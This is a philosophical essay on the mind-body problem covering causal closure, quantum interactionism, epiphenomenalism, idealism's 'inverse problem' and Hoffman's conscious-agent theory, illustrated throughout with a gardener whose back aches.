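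Some physicalists don't face the question. If "pain" simply means the state that plays a certain role in behaviour, then swapped pain and pleasure is as incoherent as a married bachelor. Many people do feel, on reflection, that creatures who scream and run from pleasure make no sense. Goff observes that this might tempt us to agree with Dennett that feeling can't be separated from function. But anyone who agrees for this reason must also say that zombies make no sense, and most philosophers find zombies conceivable.

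### Whether the hard problem is a mistake

Kastrup and the illusionists both think the hard problem rests on a mistake, but they disagree completely about what the mistake is. Kastrup says all we are ever given is experience. We infer a physical world outside it to explain three things: why experience goes with brain activity, why we all seem to share one world, and why that world doesn't obey our wishes. This inferred world is a model, and physicalists then try to derive experience from it. Kastrup compares this to a painter who points at his self-portrait and says he is the portrait. He concludes that the hard problem is an artefact of the physicalist's concepts.

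Kastrup is right that we infer the physical world, but in his comparison he confuses a concept with the thing it is about. A physicalist thinks that she is the thing her idea of a brain is about, not the idea itself, and this thing existed before anyone had the idea. Feigl had warned against a similar mistake, which he compared to confusing smoke with fire, or spots on an X-ray with tuberculosis. Kastrup also infers something outside his own experience, the thoughts of a cosmic mind, so he can't fault matter just for being inferred and has to argue that his own inference is better.

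Illusionists think the mistake is about experience. They hold that the brain represents some of its own states as having private, indescribable qualities, but that nothing actually has these qualities. The philosopher Keith Frankish, who gave the position its current name, argues that the task is to explain why such qualities seem to exist, just as explaining a conjuring trick means explaining how a woman seems to be sawn in half.

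Their challenge to dualists, which comes from the question about talk, sharpens the worry about evidence that helped lead Jackson back to physicalism. The gardener's zombie twin would also say, for the same reasons, that her pain is more than brain activity, and she would be wrong. The dualist has to hold that a law happens to make the gardener right. Even Chalmers writes that on this view consciousness can seem "something of a fortunate and optional extra".

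He replies that we know our experiences through a closer relation than cause and effect. When the gardener attends to her ache and thinks "it feels like this", the ache is part of her thought, so the zombie can't have the same thought. This could explain how she knows what her ache is like. It helps less with her belief that the ache isn't physical. That belief is a theory about the ache, and it could be wrong even if she is right about how the ache feels.

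The illusionist also needs an argument. Chalmers notes that Dennett looked into his own experience and reported finding nothing to explain except reactions and abilities. Most people who look seem to find more, and Chalmers says that informal surveys bore this out even at Tufts, where Dennett taught. They could still be wrong, since an illusion could be universal. But a mistake about pain is harder to understand than a mistake about a conjuring trick. The woman can seem to be sawn in half while she is safe, but it's hard to see how the gardener could seem to herself to be in agony and feel nothing. An illusionist answers that this seeming is only a judgement her brain makes, but anyone who thinks that the seeming itself hurts will feel that this leaves out the pain.

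A physicalist who accepts that pain exists avoids both difficulties, since on this view the pain is a brain state and can help cause the gardener's report. A dualist can say that the pain helps cause the report only if a non-physical pain can affect how the gardener's mouth moves.

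## Whether a non-physical mind can move a body

When the gardener's back aches, she puts down her fork and stands up, and it seems obvious that she does so because it hurts. But a physiologist could trace the event from the strained tissue through her nerves and brain to the muscles that straighten her, without mentioning pain. If this description is complete, there is nothing left for a non-physical ache to cause. According to Mørch, many philosophers find this reasoning so persuasive that they reject the arguments against physicalism without being sure where those arguments go wrong.

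### The closure argument

The reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Some experiences have physical effects, such as movements of the body.
2. Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause.
3. The physical effects of experiences do not regularly have two sufficient causes.
4. So the experiences that have physical effects are physical.

Step 2 is the principle of causal closure. A sufficient cause is enough, given the laws of nature, to bring about its effect. The principle allows for physical events with no cause, which may include the decay of a radon atom. The argument concerns whether physical causes leave a soul anything to do, whereas Elisabeth asked Descartes how a soul could move a body.

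Some physicalists word step 2 more strongly, claiming that no physical effect has a non-physical cause. E. J. Lowe (2000), in *Causal Closure Principles and Emergentism*, objected that this begs the question. The stronger claim and step 1 together entail the conclusion without step 3, and a dualist who accepts step 1 has no reason to grant the stronger claim. The weaker wording is fairer, but it gives dualists more ways to resist the argument.

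Interactionists deny closure. Epiphenomenalists accept closure and deny that experiences have physical effects. A few philosophers hold that closure is true and that experiences have physical effects, and accept that some movements have two causes.

### Energy from outside

People used to argue for closure from the conservation of energy. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation*, if causing something means transferring energy to it, a soul that moves an arm adds energy to the physical world, where the total is supposed to stay constant.

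A dualist could say that the mind only gives back energy it has taken from the brain. W. D. Hart proposed a "psychic energy" that converts into physical energy. Most recent defenders of interaction instead say that the law of conservation of energy doesn't apply. Energy stays constant in an isolated system, but a kettle on a stove isn't isolated, so it can gain energy without breaking the law. Robert Larmer argued in 1986 that interactionists don't break the law either, because they deny that the body is isolated. Brian Pitts and Alin Cucu have since defended this as the dualist's best reply.

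Physicists treat conservation of energy as conditional because of Emmy Noether's 1918 theorem, which connects conservation laws with symmetries. Roughly, a system conserves energy if and only if the laws governing it are the same at every time, and momentum if and only if they are the same at every place. If a soul pushes on a brain at one moment and not the next, the brain doesn't meet the condition for conserving energy, and there is no physical reason to expect that its energy will balance.

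This seems to me a good reply to anyone who thinks conservation of energy rules out souls in principle. Conservation is a weak argument for causal closure anyway, because many different futures have the same total energy, and the total doesn't determine which of them happens. But a dualist who gives this reply expects small amounts of energy to appear in brains from no physical source, and scientists can look for that.

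### What physiologists have found

The better evidence for closure comes from physiology. Descartes thought that matter obeyed mechanical laws but made an exception for the human mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Papineau argues that philosophers gave up this exception in the 1950s and 1960s because clear evidence had emerged that ordinary physical causes were enough to explain what happens even inside living bodies. On this account, physicalism rose in response to what scientists had found in cells and nerves, where a special mental force should have shown up if one existed.

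This is an inference from the processes that physiologists have examined to the ones they haven't, and nobody has followed a voluntary movement through every neuron. Chalmers says that although no experiment has revealed an effect of mind on matter, none has ruled one out. Physicists recognise four basic forces and could in principle add another. But if minds regularly moved bodies, we might expect to have found some trace of it. Cucu answers that the effects would be "gentle", slightly altering a brain that is already active. That would explain why nobody has noticed them, but it also makes the claim harder to test.

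In 2023 Cucu, in *Turning the Tables*, went further and argued that neuroscience supports interaction. He considers movements that people make without any outside cue. Neuroscientists have traced the activity before such a movement back from the muscles, through the motor areas of the cortex, to the front of the brain and the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep inside it. Cucu asks what makes the first neurons in this sequence fire faster, and he finds no good physical candidate:

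- Signals from the senses are out, because the experiments exclude cues and cued movements take a different path through the brain.
- Hormones act too slowly.
- Pacemaker cells fire without any input, but he thinks they exist only in the heart, and they keep too regular a rhythm.
- Chance events, such as an unusually fast molecule knocking open a channel in a neuron, are too rare.

He concludes that these neurons probably change without any balancing loss of energy elsewhere, as interactionists would predict.

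Some of these exclusions are weak. Physiologists have found neurons in the brain that fire without input, for example in the network that drives breathing. On chance events, Cucu cites a frog nerve ending where each release site spontaneously releases its chemical messenger once every 100 to 1,000 seconds. That is rare at one site, but a neuron in the brain may have connections with as many as 10,000 others. If each connection behaved like a release site in the frog, the neuron would receive 10 to 100 spontaneous releases every second.

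Cucu could say that this accounts for a neuron's steady background firing but not for the rise before a movement. Yet the rise can have earlier causes at every stage without a first neuron starting it, just as a storm has no first gust. Neurons constantly stimulate one another, and in 2012 Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed that the natural ebb and flow of this activity influences when people move. Cucu replies that a brain about to act differs measurably from one that isn't, and that the mind may itself cause the ebb and flow. The difference does need explaining, but earlier brain activity is an obvious place to look. Cucu has shown that physiologists' explanation of voluntary movement is incomplete, but not that it fails.

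Other dualists hope that complex systems obey laws that don't follow from the laws of particles, and that consciousness causes the new behaviour in brains. Mørch points out that the philosophers who believe in such laws usually find them in plant cells and bacteria as well. These dualists would have to attribute consciousness to those too, or explain why the cause is mental only in brains.

### Choosing quantum outcomes

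Quantum mechanics seems to leave room for a non-physical mind to affect the body. Physicists describe a particle by a wave function, which can put it in a superposition, a combination of several states such as being here and being there. The wave function normally changes smoothly and predictably, but a measurement always gives one definite result, and on the standard account the wave function then "collapses" to that result. The theory gives the probability of each result but doesn't determine which one occurs. The neuroscientist John Eccles and others therefore suggested that the mind decides the result.

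It isn't clear that such decisions could affect the muscles. Whether a neuron fires usually depends on so many particles that their random behavior averages out. The brain might amplify a single event, as the weather can amplify a small disturbance. Alternatively, large parts of the brain might be in superposition together, though most scientists think the brain is too warm and noisy for that to last.

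Even if the mind could act at this level, its choices would conflict with quantum mechanics, the theory that was supposed to allow for them. Suppose a quantum event in the gardener's brain has a probability of 0.2 of making a certain neuron fire, and that she stands up if it does. Over 1,000 such events, with her brain in the same physical state each time, the neuron should fire about 200 times, and rarely fewer than 160 or more than 240. But if her mind chose the outcome, and she wanted to stand on 500 of those occasions, the neuron would fire 500 times.

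If she happens to want to stand exactly 200 times, the total will be right, but the odds will still be wrong, because the probability is supposed to be 0.2 on every occasion, whatever she wants. There should be only about 40 firings among the 200 occasions when she wanted to stand, but her mind would have produced 200. So a mind can make a useful difference only by changing the odds.

An interactionist could answer that quantum probabilities don't hold in conscious brains. Chalmers mentions this option, and it is coherent. But Mørch notes that there is currently no evidence for such an exception, so the interactionist would be revising current physics rather than working within it.

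### Triggering collapse

In a 2022 paper that Mørch describes, Chalmers and Kelvin McQueen propose instead that consciousness makes the wave function collapse without choosing the result. The physicists John von Neumann and Eugene Wigner had suggested that a measurement is fundamentally an observation by a conscious being. Physicists have no agreed definition of measurement, so this would fill a gap. The idea later became popular with New Age writers, which may have hurt its reputation.

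Suppose a particle is in a superposition of left and right, and the gardener looks at a detector. The superposition spreads to the detector, then to her eyes, then to the part of her brain on which her experience depends. If nothing stopped this, her experience would be a superposition of seeing "left" and seeing "right". Chalmers and McQueen propose that consciousness resists superposition, so the whole system quickly collapses to one result. The usual probabilities still hold, so an outcome with a probability of 0.2 occurs about 200 times in 1,000.

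They first considered the simpler idea that consciousness can never be in a superposition. The problem is the quantum Zeno effect, in which constant measurement stops a system from changing. If consciousness could never enter a superposition, it would in effect be measuring itself all the time, and the gardener's experience would freeze. They therefore allow brief superpositions. This raises the question of what it is like to be in a superposition of seeing blue everywhere and seeing orange everywhere, which is awkward because part of the theory's appeal is the thought that nobody could be in such a state.

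Theories that put the collapse in different places make slightly different predictions, so experiments could in principle test this one, though Mørch says this wasn't feasible in practice when she wrote. A positive result wouldn't establish dualism, because a physicalist could say that the brain processes underlying consciousness, rather than consciousness itself, resist superposition. In some interpretations of quantum mechanics, collapse never happens or happens at random with no observer involved.

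Chalmers notes the irony that philosophers reject interaction because they think it conflicts with physics, while many physicists reject this reading of quantum mechanics because it is dualistic. He is right that neither group can simply rely on the other. The proposal does show that a non-physical mind could affect matter without changing the statistics that quantum mechanics predicts.

But the gardener believes that the ache makes her stand up when she would otherwise have gone on digging. On this theory, her consciousness ensures that something definite happens in her brain, and chance settles whether she stands up or keeps digging. The odds would be the same if she felt a pleasant glow instead of an ache. Chalmers has suggested that even a random causal role may be good enough. Such a role makes consciousness part of the causal order, but it doesn't let anyone's reasons affect what they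 do.

### A mind without effects

Epiphenomenalists accept closure and conclude that the ache has no effects. On their view, the laws run one way, from brain to experience. The gardener's brain causes both the ache and her standing up, so the ache regularly comes before the standing without causing it. The biologist Thomas Huxley made this idea well known in the nineteenth century, drawing partly on his observations of reflexes in frogs.

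Most people find epiphenomenalism unbelievable. Chalmers replies that we observe only that certain experiences are followed by certain actions. We would observe the same thing if epiphenomenalism were true, and would naturally come to believe that the experiences caused the actions. This is a fair answer to anyone who claims to see an ache producing a movement, but it isn't a reason to accept epiphenomenalism. Chalmers himself calls the view counterintuitive, though not incoherent.

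Jerry Fodor wrote that if his wanting isn't responsible for his reaching, or his itching for his scratching, "it's the end of the world". Mørch explains why this worry goes beyond the usual one about free will. People who doubt free will still accept that a person's wishes move her, even if she couldn't have wished otherwise. Epiphenomenalists deny that her wishes move her at all, which makes her more like someone watching a film of her life. They can soften this by treating intentions as physical and saying that only feelings have no effects, but then love could never lead anyone to hug a friend. That would be sad, but its sadness isn't evidence that epiphenomenalism is false.

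William James asked why experience would have evolved if it does nothing. Jackson, while he was still an epiphenomenalist, replied that evolution produces many by-products. A polar bear's coat evolved because it is warm, and its weight is a by-product that doesn't help the bear. Critics answer that any coat thick enough to be warm will be heavy, whereas nothing in physics makes a brain state hurt. That is true, but the epiphenomenalist already accepts basic laws linking brain states with experience. Given those laws, evolution only has to select the brain states for the experiences to occur.

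This leaves the puzzle of psychophysical harmony unsolved, but interactionists face it too, since they need a law by which pain causes withdrawal rather than approach.

The more serious trouble concerns what we say and know about our own experience. When the gardener tells her neighbour that her back aches, the ache plays no part in producing the words. Chalmers calls the resulting problem the paradox of phenomenal judgment. In outline:

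1. To know about something, a person needs a belief that the thing helped to cause.
2. If epiphenomenalism is true, experiences cause nothing.
3. So if epiphenomenalism is true, nobody knows about their own experiences.

This generalizes the worry about evidence that helped lead Jackson to give up the view. As Chalmers replied to the illusionists, the gardener's ache can be part of her belief that it feels like this, so it doesn't need to cause that belief. He adds that interactionists need some such account too, because we seem to know a present pain more directly than we know anything that merely affects us.

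This reply is plausible for the ache she has now. It is harder to apply to the ache she had yesterday, which isn't part of any belief she has today and, on this view, had no effect on her memory. The epiphenomenalist can appeal to a common cause. We can know from a falling barometer that a storm is coming, although neither causes the other, because a drop in air pressure causes both. Likewise, yesterday's brain state caused both the ache and the memory. This connection seems enough for her to know about the ache if the law linking brain states with aches is reliable, but she has to rely on remembered experiences to find out whether it is.

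The reply also doesn't explain what she says aloud. If her belief contains the ache, the belief is partly non-physical, and that part has no effect on her speech. So on this view, when a dualist writes a book about the mystery of pain, neither the pain nor any awareness of it causes the writing, and readers have less reason to take the book as evidence that its author feels anything. We ordinarily suppose that other people are in pain because pain explains what they do, but an epiphenomenalist can't use that explanation. They can still argue that similar brains probably go with similar experiences, since a world in which only one brain had experiences would need a very odd law. This is a decent argument for other minds, but it makes the gardener's groan evidence of her pain only as a sign of the state of her brain.

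### Two causes for one movement

A dualist who accepts both causal closure and the power of experience to move the body can say that the gardener's standing up has two causes, a brain event and an experience. Similarly, someone shot in the head and the heart at the same moment dies of two wounds, either of which would have been enough. Eugene Mills defends this view.

Mills considers the objection that a cause must contribute something, so if the brain already settles everything about the movement, the ache can't be a cause. He replies that a sufficient cause doesn't have to explain every feature of its effect. A rock may be enough to break a window without explaining why this is the third broken window of the year. The example is correct but doesn't help the dualist much, because being the third depends on how this breakage relates to others, whereas the ache is supposed to contribute to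 the movement itself.

The worse problem is coincidence. Two bullets may strike at once by accident or because two people planned it, but here two causes would have to produce the same movement whenever anyone acted on a feeling. Physical laws lead from the gardener's brain state to her standing up, and a separate law leads from her ache to the same movement. The laws could have differed in many ways, and nothing explains why their results match. They must match even when the brain fails to produce the movement, because if the ache then produced it alone, closure would be false.

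Lowe's proposal avoids double causation. He noticed that if a brain event causes a decision and the decision causes a movement, the brain event is still a sufficient physical cause of the movement. Closure as worded in step 2 is therefore true, even though a non-physical decision helped cause the movement. A physicalist can strengthen the principle to require a sufficient physical cause at every time when the movement has any cause. Lowe answers that the decision could occur at the same time as the brain event that causes it.

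The philosopher Christopher Peacocke had argued that such cases still involve two causes. If you press a button to light a bonfire electrically, and seeing you do it prompts me to put a match to the wood, the fire has two sufficient causes, even though I acted only because you did. Lowe replies that the button would have lit the fire without me, whereas in his own case the brain event would not have moved the body without the decision. His case therefore has a single chain of causes, one of which is mental.

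Lowe also has a reason for positing the link. If a falling slate kills a man walking to the well, we call it a coincidence, unless a neighbour's tripwire dislodged the slate as he passed. Neuroscientists find many separate chains of neural events that converge on one movement, with nothing obvious to coordinate them. Lowe suggests that a decision coordinates them, as the tripwire coordinates the slate's fall with the man's walk, but that the decision's role is invisible to anyone who looks only for physical causes.

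But this replaces one coincidence with another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the main objection is that every mental state just happens to have the effect we would expect its physical cause to have by itself in other circumstances. Suppose neurons in a laboratory dish pass on a signal with no mind involved, while similar neurons in the gardener can do so only through a decision. It would be remarkable luck if the results always agreed, but if they didn't, a physiologist could discover the difference, and Lowe would lose the advantage of being compatible with everything physiologists find.

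Lowe doubts that it makes sense to call basic laws coincidental, since nothing more basic could have made them agree or disagree. Weir objects instead that Lowe's theory is needlessly complicated. It predicts the same movements as epiphenomenalism but with more causal connections, and we normally prefer the simpler of two theories that explain the same things. This objection seems right if movements are the only things to explain. But Lowe's theory preserves the belief that the gardener stands up because she decides to, and a dualist who finds epiphenomenalism absurd may think that is worth some extra complexity.

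### Where this leaves idealists

A follower of Berkeley can accept all the evidence for closure and draw a different conclusion. On this view, as Mørch explains, physiologists have found regularities among perceptions. Anyone who looked at the gardener's nerves and then her muscles would see certain things in a certain order. That order doesn't show that nerves move muscles, since for Berkeley ideas are passive and only minds act.

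Berkeley thinks a gardener's will does move her body, and this raises a difficulty for him. If the regular order of nature already includes her standing up, her willing seems to add nothing, and if her willing alters that order, physiologists should be able to detect the change. Berkeley can say that God arranges the order to suit what she wills. Leibniz, who denied that mind and body affect each other at all, thought God had set them up in advance to agree, like two clocks that chime together. For those who already accept such a God, this explains why willing and movement coincide, which is a puzzle for anyone who thinks an action has both a mental and a physical cause.

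Cosmic idealists can answer this question without appealing to God. Physiologists have good evidence that causes of the kind physicists describe are enough to move a body, but none about whether those causes are, in their inner nature, experiences. A cosmic idealist can therefore agree that the physicists' account of the movement is complete and add that experience moves the body. Panpsychists can give the same reply, and it is the main reason Chalmers takes both views seriously.

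Cosmic idealism helps the gardener only if her ache is among the experiences that cause physical events. If the cosmic mind's experiences ground hers, her ache inherits their effects, but this depends on solving the constitution problem of how the cosmic mind's experiences could constitute human ones. If human minds are instead basic, alongside the cosmic one, Chalmers argues that the idealist faces the same choice as the dualist. Either her mind changes the cosmic experiences that make up the physical world, and causal closure fails, or it doesn't, and her ache has no physical effects.

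Yetter-Chappell's theory, on his reading, is in this position. The gardener's body is part of the tapestry but her backache is not, and the tapestry is supposed to follow the laws that physicists have found. So if the ache makes her stand up, it must alter the tapestry in a way those laws don't predict. The idealist has a small advantage, since one experience would be acting on others, but the closure argument requires only that the movement already have a sufficient cause without the ache.

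## Whether matter can be explained from consciousness

An idealist can say that experience moves the gardener's body only if her body and everything else physicists describe consist of experience. Idealists therefore have to explain things that aren't conscious, such as a garden fork, in terms of consciousness. This task has no established name, but "the inverse problem" is a fair description because it reverses the hard problem, which requires physicalists to explain experiences such as pain in terms of matter.

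The inverse problem has three parts: how a physical world could arise from experience, how a mind could have states it isn't conscious of, and why some things, such as forks, seem to have no mind. It makes sense to begin with the physical world, because an idealist has to explain how there can be brains and forks before explaining how they relate to minds.

### What physicists don't tell us about matter

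When philosophers speak of a "hard problem of matter", they mean the question of what matter is in itself, apart from what it does, rather than whether it can be explained from consciousness. Mørch explains the problem in Nautilus' *Is Matter Conscious?* and credits the phrase to Galen Strawson. Russell pointed out that mass and charge are matters of what things do. Solidity is too, since for a fork to be solid is just for it to keep other things out of the space it occupies. The question would therefore arise even if the world consisted of Newton's hard little particles, and learning more physics wouldn't answer it. Mørch compares physicists to people who have worked out a program without finding out what hardware it runs on.

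People can ask this question whether or not they think consciousness is basic, but idealists care about it because they think answering it also solves the inverse problem. Mørch argues that something must stand in the relations physicists describe, since otherwise nothing would distinguish the actual universe from a piece of mathematics. She then points out that we know one thing that isn't just a matter of relations, which is experience. Someone who had never seen or heard of red could hallucinate a red patch and learn what red is like without learning anything about tomatoes, wavelengths or brains. Experience could therefore be what stands in the relations, and an electron could be a stream of very simple experiences that attracts and repels other such streams.

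Some philosophers think there is nothing more to particles than their relations. If they are right, there is no gap to fill. Mørch's view that there is something more seems more natural, though it rests on an intuition. It is a bigger step to say that experience fills the gap because it is the only candidate we know. All the experience we know of goes with brains, which are unusual objects. Mørch answers that if the brain is wholly material, it would be odd for its inner nature to differ from that of all other matter. That is a good answer to someone who already agrees that experience is the inner nature of the brain. Mørch defends panpsychism, but an idealist can use her whole argument and add that matter has no other basic properties.

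### Why the inverse problem looks easier

The idealist's argument that experience could make up a physical world runs roughly like this:

1. When physicists describe something, they say only how it is structured and how it behaves.
2. So anything with that structure and behaviour makes their description true.
3. Experiences have structure, and they may be able to affect one another.
4. So experiences could make everything physicists say true.

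Chalmers relies on something like the second step when he says that idealists can be realists about the physical world. On this view, once we know that some experiences play the role of an electron, there is no further question why an electron is there, just as there is no further question how DNA is a gene once we know it plays the role of one. By contrast, it still seems reasonable to ask why a brain state hurts. If our concepts of physical things are purely structural, this difference gives idealists a good reason to expect that they can derive matter from consciousness, even though physicalists fail to derive consciousness from matter. But it shows only that experiences could play these roles, not that any of them do.

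### Three colours and three points

Suppose we could measure how different someone's experiences of red, orange and green are from one another, and found that red and orange differ by 3 units, orange and green by 4, and red and green by 5. (The numbers are invented, but red does look more like orange than like green.) Three points on a sheet of paper can have the same pattern, with A and B 3 centimetres apart, B and C 4, and A and C 5. Red then corresponds to A, orange to B and green to C. Every fact about the distances has a counterpart in the colours, including the fact that the points form a triangle with a right angle at B.

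The match leaves out the effects of distance. A small weight at A attracts one at B nearly three times as strongly as it would attract the same weight at C, because gravity weakens with the square of the distance. A snail can't crawl from A to C without passing through the places between. But red doesn't act more strongly on orange than on green, and someone can see green immediately after red. An idealist therefore needs experiences whose similarity affects how they act on one another, which ordinary colour experiences don't provide.

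The match is also very easy to get. We could assign the numbers 3, 4 and 5 to the pairs formed by a spoon, a hat and a pond, and they would match the triangle too. The mathematician Max Newman raised this problem for Russell in 1928. If physicists claim only that some relations with a certain structure exist, almost any collection with enough members makes the claim true. The idealist has to reply that only real relations count, such as how alike two colours look, and not relations we make up. That restriction is reasonable, but the idealist must then find real relations among experiences that have the structure physicists describe.

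Three colours are an easy case, because any three differences fit some triangle as long as none is greater than the other two combined. A hundred points in space have 4,950 distances between them, but 294 numbers specify the whole arrangement, so the distances must agree with one another in many ways. If an idealist just assumes that thousands of experiences happen to differ by the right amounts, this agreement is left unexplained. This problem is much like the explanatory objection to Mill.

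### Finding room for space and time

Micro-idealists need a relation between separate minds that could serve as distance, and Chalmers considers several candidates. One person's experiences can occur together in one consciousness, but this relation holds only within a single mind. Two people can feel empathy for each other or attend to the same thing, but these relations seem to reduce to facts about each person separately.

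Some physicists think that space and time are not basic. In versions of string theory and loop quantum gravity, they come from a deeper structure. That structure usually includes a space of its own, often with more dimensions, so idealists would have to explain that space instead. Idealists could also accept that space and time are basic and not mental. Chalmers thinks the resulting view would still be closer to idealism than to most traditional views, but strictly speaking it would no longer be idealism.

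Cosmic idealists can look for spatial relations such as distance within a single mind, as when a gardener sees a fork to the left of a wall. But it is the fork that seems to be on the left, not her experience of it. Hylas, a character in Berkeley's *Three Dialogues*, draws a similar distinction when he objects to idealism, and G. E. Moore based "The Refutation of Idealism" (1903) on it. Moore argued that someone with a sensation of blue is aware of something that is not itself an experience.

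If Moore is right, a cosmic mind could experience a world spread out in space without any of its experiences being spread out. Chalmers observes that the cosmic mind then seems to be hallucinating, since there is no such world apart from its experiences. He suggests that it might be imagining a world rather than seeming to perceive one, or that its experiences might not have objects at all, as some Hindu and Buddhist philosophers believe of the deepest kind of experience. These replies avoid the hallucination, but they don't explain what distance is. On Chalmers's own account, the structure of the experiences, rather than their objects, constitutes the world. So the idealist can't use the fact that the fork seems to be on the left to explain distance.

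Time raises a similar difficulty. If the cosmic mind has one experience after another, its experiences are already in time, and the idealist hasn't explained time. If it has a single experience in which events seem to follow one another, the order again belongs to what it experiences. Relativity makes this worse, because observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events happen at the same moment, and no observer's answer is the correct one. We experience one present at a time, so it is unclear what an experience with the structure of relativistic time would be like. Chalmers treats this as an open question. The difficulty doesn't refute idealism, but it leaves the claim that experiences can have the structure of space and time largely unsupported.

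### Feelings that have effects by nature

Idealists also need to explain why things affect one another as they do. On a common view, a thing's inner nature doesn't settle how it tends to behave, because the same nature could have gone with different behaviour. If so, we couldn't tell from a complete list of experiences what any of them does, and idealists would need basic facts about causes as well as about experience.

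Mørch claims that pain by its nature makes its subject try to get rid of it, and that love similarly disposes people to seek out those they love. On this view, pain couldn't exist without tending to produce avoidance, though a simple robot could avoid things without feeling pain. If every basic experience were like this, what experiences feel like would determine what happens next, and the laws of nature would need no further basis. Chalmers calls this an "especially pure" form of idealism and thinks it suits a cosmic mind particularly well, because it seems natural for one experience to lead to another within a single mind.

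The claim is plausible for pain but much less so for other experiences. It is hard to say, for example, what seeing turquoise disposes anyone to do. Physical laws are also exact. Two electrons repel each other with a quarter of the force when they are twice as far apart, so an idealist who thinks of repulsion as a kind of aversion needs a feeling that by its nature weakens in precisely this way. Nothing about pain suggests such precision. This doesn't refute the idealist, since an electron's feelings needn't resemble ours. But the idealist is supposing a feeling that fits a law physicists have already found, rather than deriving the law from the feeling.

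Followers of Hume avoid the problem by denying that anything makes one event follow another. They think a law only describes a regular pattern in events. An idealist can say this about patterns of experience as easily as a physicalist can about patterns of particles. Neither can then explain why the patterns continue, so the Humean view doesn't favour either side.

### Whether the experiences could exist without matter

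Idealists who reject physicalism because zombies are conceivable face a similar challenge. If we can conceive of all the experiences they posit occurring without any matter, then by their own reasoning matter is something over and above experience.

This objection works fairly well against Berkeley and Mill, who rely on the experiences of observers. The gardener's whole life could have been a perfect delusion, and so, it seems, could everyone else's. Berkeley and Mill would answer that an orderly, permanent delusion of a garden, shared by everyone, is simply a real garden. Many people will feel that this answer leaves out the garden itself.

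Realist idealists have a better answer, because they also posit experiences that play the roles of the fork's atoms. To conceive of all these experiences without a fork, we would have to imagine something that is heavy, has four prongs, turns the soil and eventually rusts, but isn't a fork. That seems incoherent. The objector can still insist that a real fork must be non-mental underneath. Mørch's definition of "physical" excludes anything that is mental at the basic level, and an idealist should agree that nothing is physical in that sense. But nobody learns from using a fork that it is non-mental underneath, so it's hard to see why this should be part of what we mean by "fork".

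If the right structure is enough for a fork to exist, a mind would create a universe by imagining it in complete detail. Chalmers is willing to consider this, and describes a model in which a vastly intelligent mind simulates our universe in its imagination. Anyone who thinks imagined forks could never be real, however detailed the imagining, has a reason to doubt that structure is enough.

### Hoffman's conscious agents

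The idealists discussed so far take the structure of the world from physics and suppose that experiences have that structure. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman wants to derive it from experience instead. He can hardly take it from physics, because he thinks evolution shaped our senses to guide useful behaviour, not to show us the true structure of anything. He compares space and time to a virtual-reality headset, and he believes that only conscious agents that affect one another exist behind it.

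Hoffman, Prakash and Chattopadhyay (2024), in *Traces of Consciousness*, assume that experiences, choices and actions exist and that experiences come in a sequence. They don't try to explain what makes experience possible, calling it a "miracle" of the theory. An agent's experience leads with some probability to a choice of action, the action changes the state of the network of agents, and that state leads to the agent's next experience. Combining these steps gives the probability of passing from any experience to any other. Because each probability depends only on the current state, the sequence is a Markov chain.

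Hoffman (2025), in *Consciousness And Its Spacetime Headset*, uses the example of a broken traffic light that changes colour with these probabilities:

| Colour now | Next red | Next green | Next yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Green | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Yellow | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Suppose an observer can't see green. After red, the light may be red again at once, with a probability of 0.2, or turn green, with a probability of 0.3. When it leaves green, it goes to red four times out of five, so the chance that it returns to red by way of green is 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.24. For her, the chance that red follows red is therefore 0.2 + 0.24, or 0.44, and the chance that yellow follows red is 0.56. Hoffman calls the pattern she sees a trace of the full pattern.

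Hoffman and his colleagues have proved that if the neighbour's pattern is a trace of the gardener's, and the gardener's is a trace of the postman's, then the neighbour's is also a trace of the postman's. This puts observers in a partial order, in which some observers see part of what others see and many pairs can't be compared. They have also proved that a trace preserves long-run proportions, so someone who can't see green will see about 27 reds for every 28 yellows, as a person who sees every colour does. Hoffman and Prakash explain in *A Multiscale Logic of Collective Intelligence* that the formula for traces is more than half a century old and that they discovered the order.

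The most striking result from Hoffman and his colleagues is that if an agent goes through four experiences in a fixed cycle, some functions that describe its long-term behaviour have the same form as the wave function of a particle that no force acts on. They propose that the particle's position corresponds to a place in the cycle, and time to the number of steps. For the longest wave that fits the cycle, the particle's momentum is Planck's constant divided by four.

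The theorem establishes only the shared form, and the correspondence between agents and particles is a proposal. Anything that repeats in a cycle of four, such as the seasons or a four-stroke engine, has functions of this form, so the form is not evidence that particles consist of experiences. Planck's constant also comes from physicists' measurements, not from the agents.

Hoffman and his colleagues also suggest that a particle's mass corresponds to the entropy rate, which measures how unpredictable the next experience is on average. A perfect cycle is completely predictable, so it would have no mass, like light. But the entropy rate grows very slowly with the number of states. To reproduce the ratio between a proton's mass and an electron's, about 1,836, they need roughly 10<sup>552</sup> states, far more than the 10<sup>80</sup> or so particles in the observable universe.

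For spin they use the determinant of the table of probabilities, which can take any value from −1 to 1. They want only the spins 0, ½ and 1, so they assign spin 0 to a determinant of 0, spin 1 to a determinant of 1 or −1, and spin ½ to everything in between. The rule gives the right values because they chose it to do so.

Hoffman's account of distance improves on the example of the three colours, because it depends on how experiences lead to one another. He uses the average number of steps from one state to another and back. The mathematicians Peter Doyle and Jean Steiner showed that the square root of this number behaves like an ordinary distance. In a working traffic light, it takes three steps to go from any colour to any other and back, so the colours are all √3 apart and form an equilateral triangle.

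A cycle of five colours, however, would give five points that are all equally distant from one another, an arrangement that is impossible in three-dimensional space. Longer cycles need still more dimensions. Hoffman proposes that as cycles get longer they approach the spacetime of special relativity, which has only three dimensions of space, so he needs a further step to remove the extra dimensions.

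Hoffman also tries to explain why moving clocks run slow and moving rulers shrink. An observer who misses some of the colours counts fewer steps, so her clock runs slow. If she sees 64 colours in a cycle of 100, the steps she counts and the steps between any two colours both fall to 64 per cent. Hoffman takes the square root of both, which gives 80 per cent, the correct figure for an object moving at six-tenths of the speed of light. But the figure is correct because we chose the number of colours to match that speed. Every distance in the cycle also shrinks by the same amount, whereas in relativity a moving ruler shrinks only along its direction of motion.

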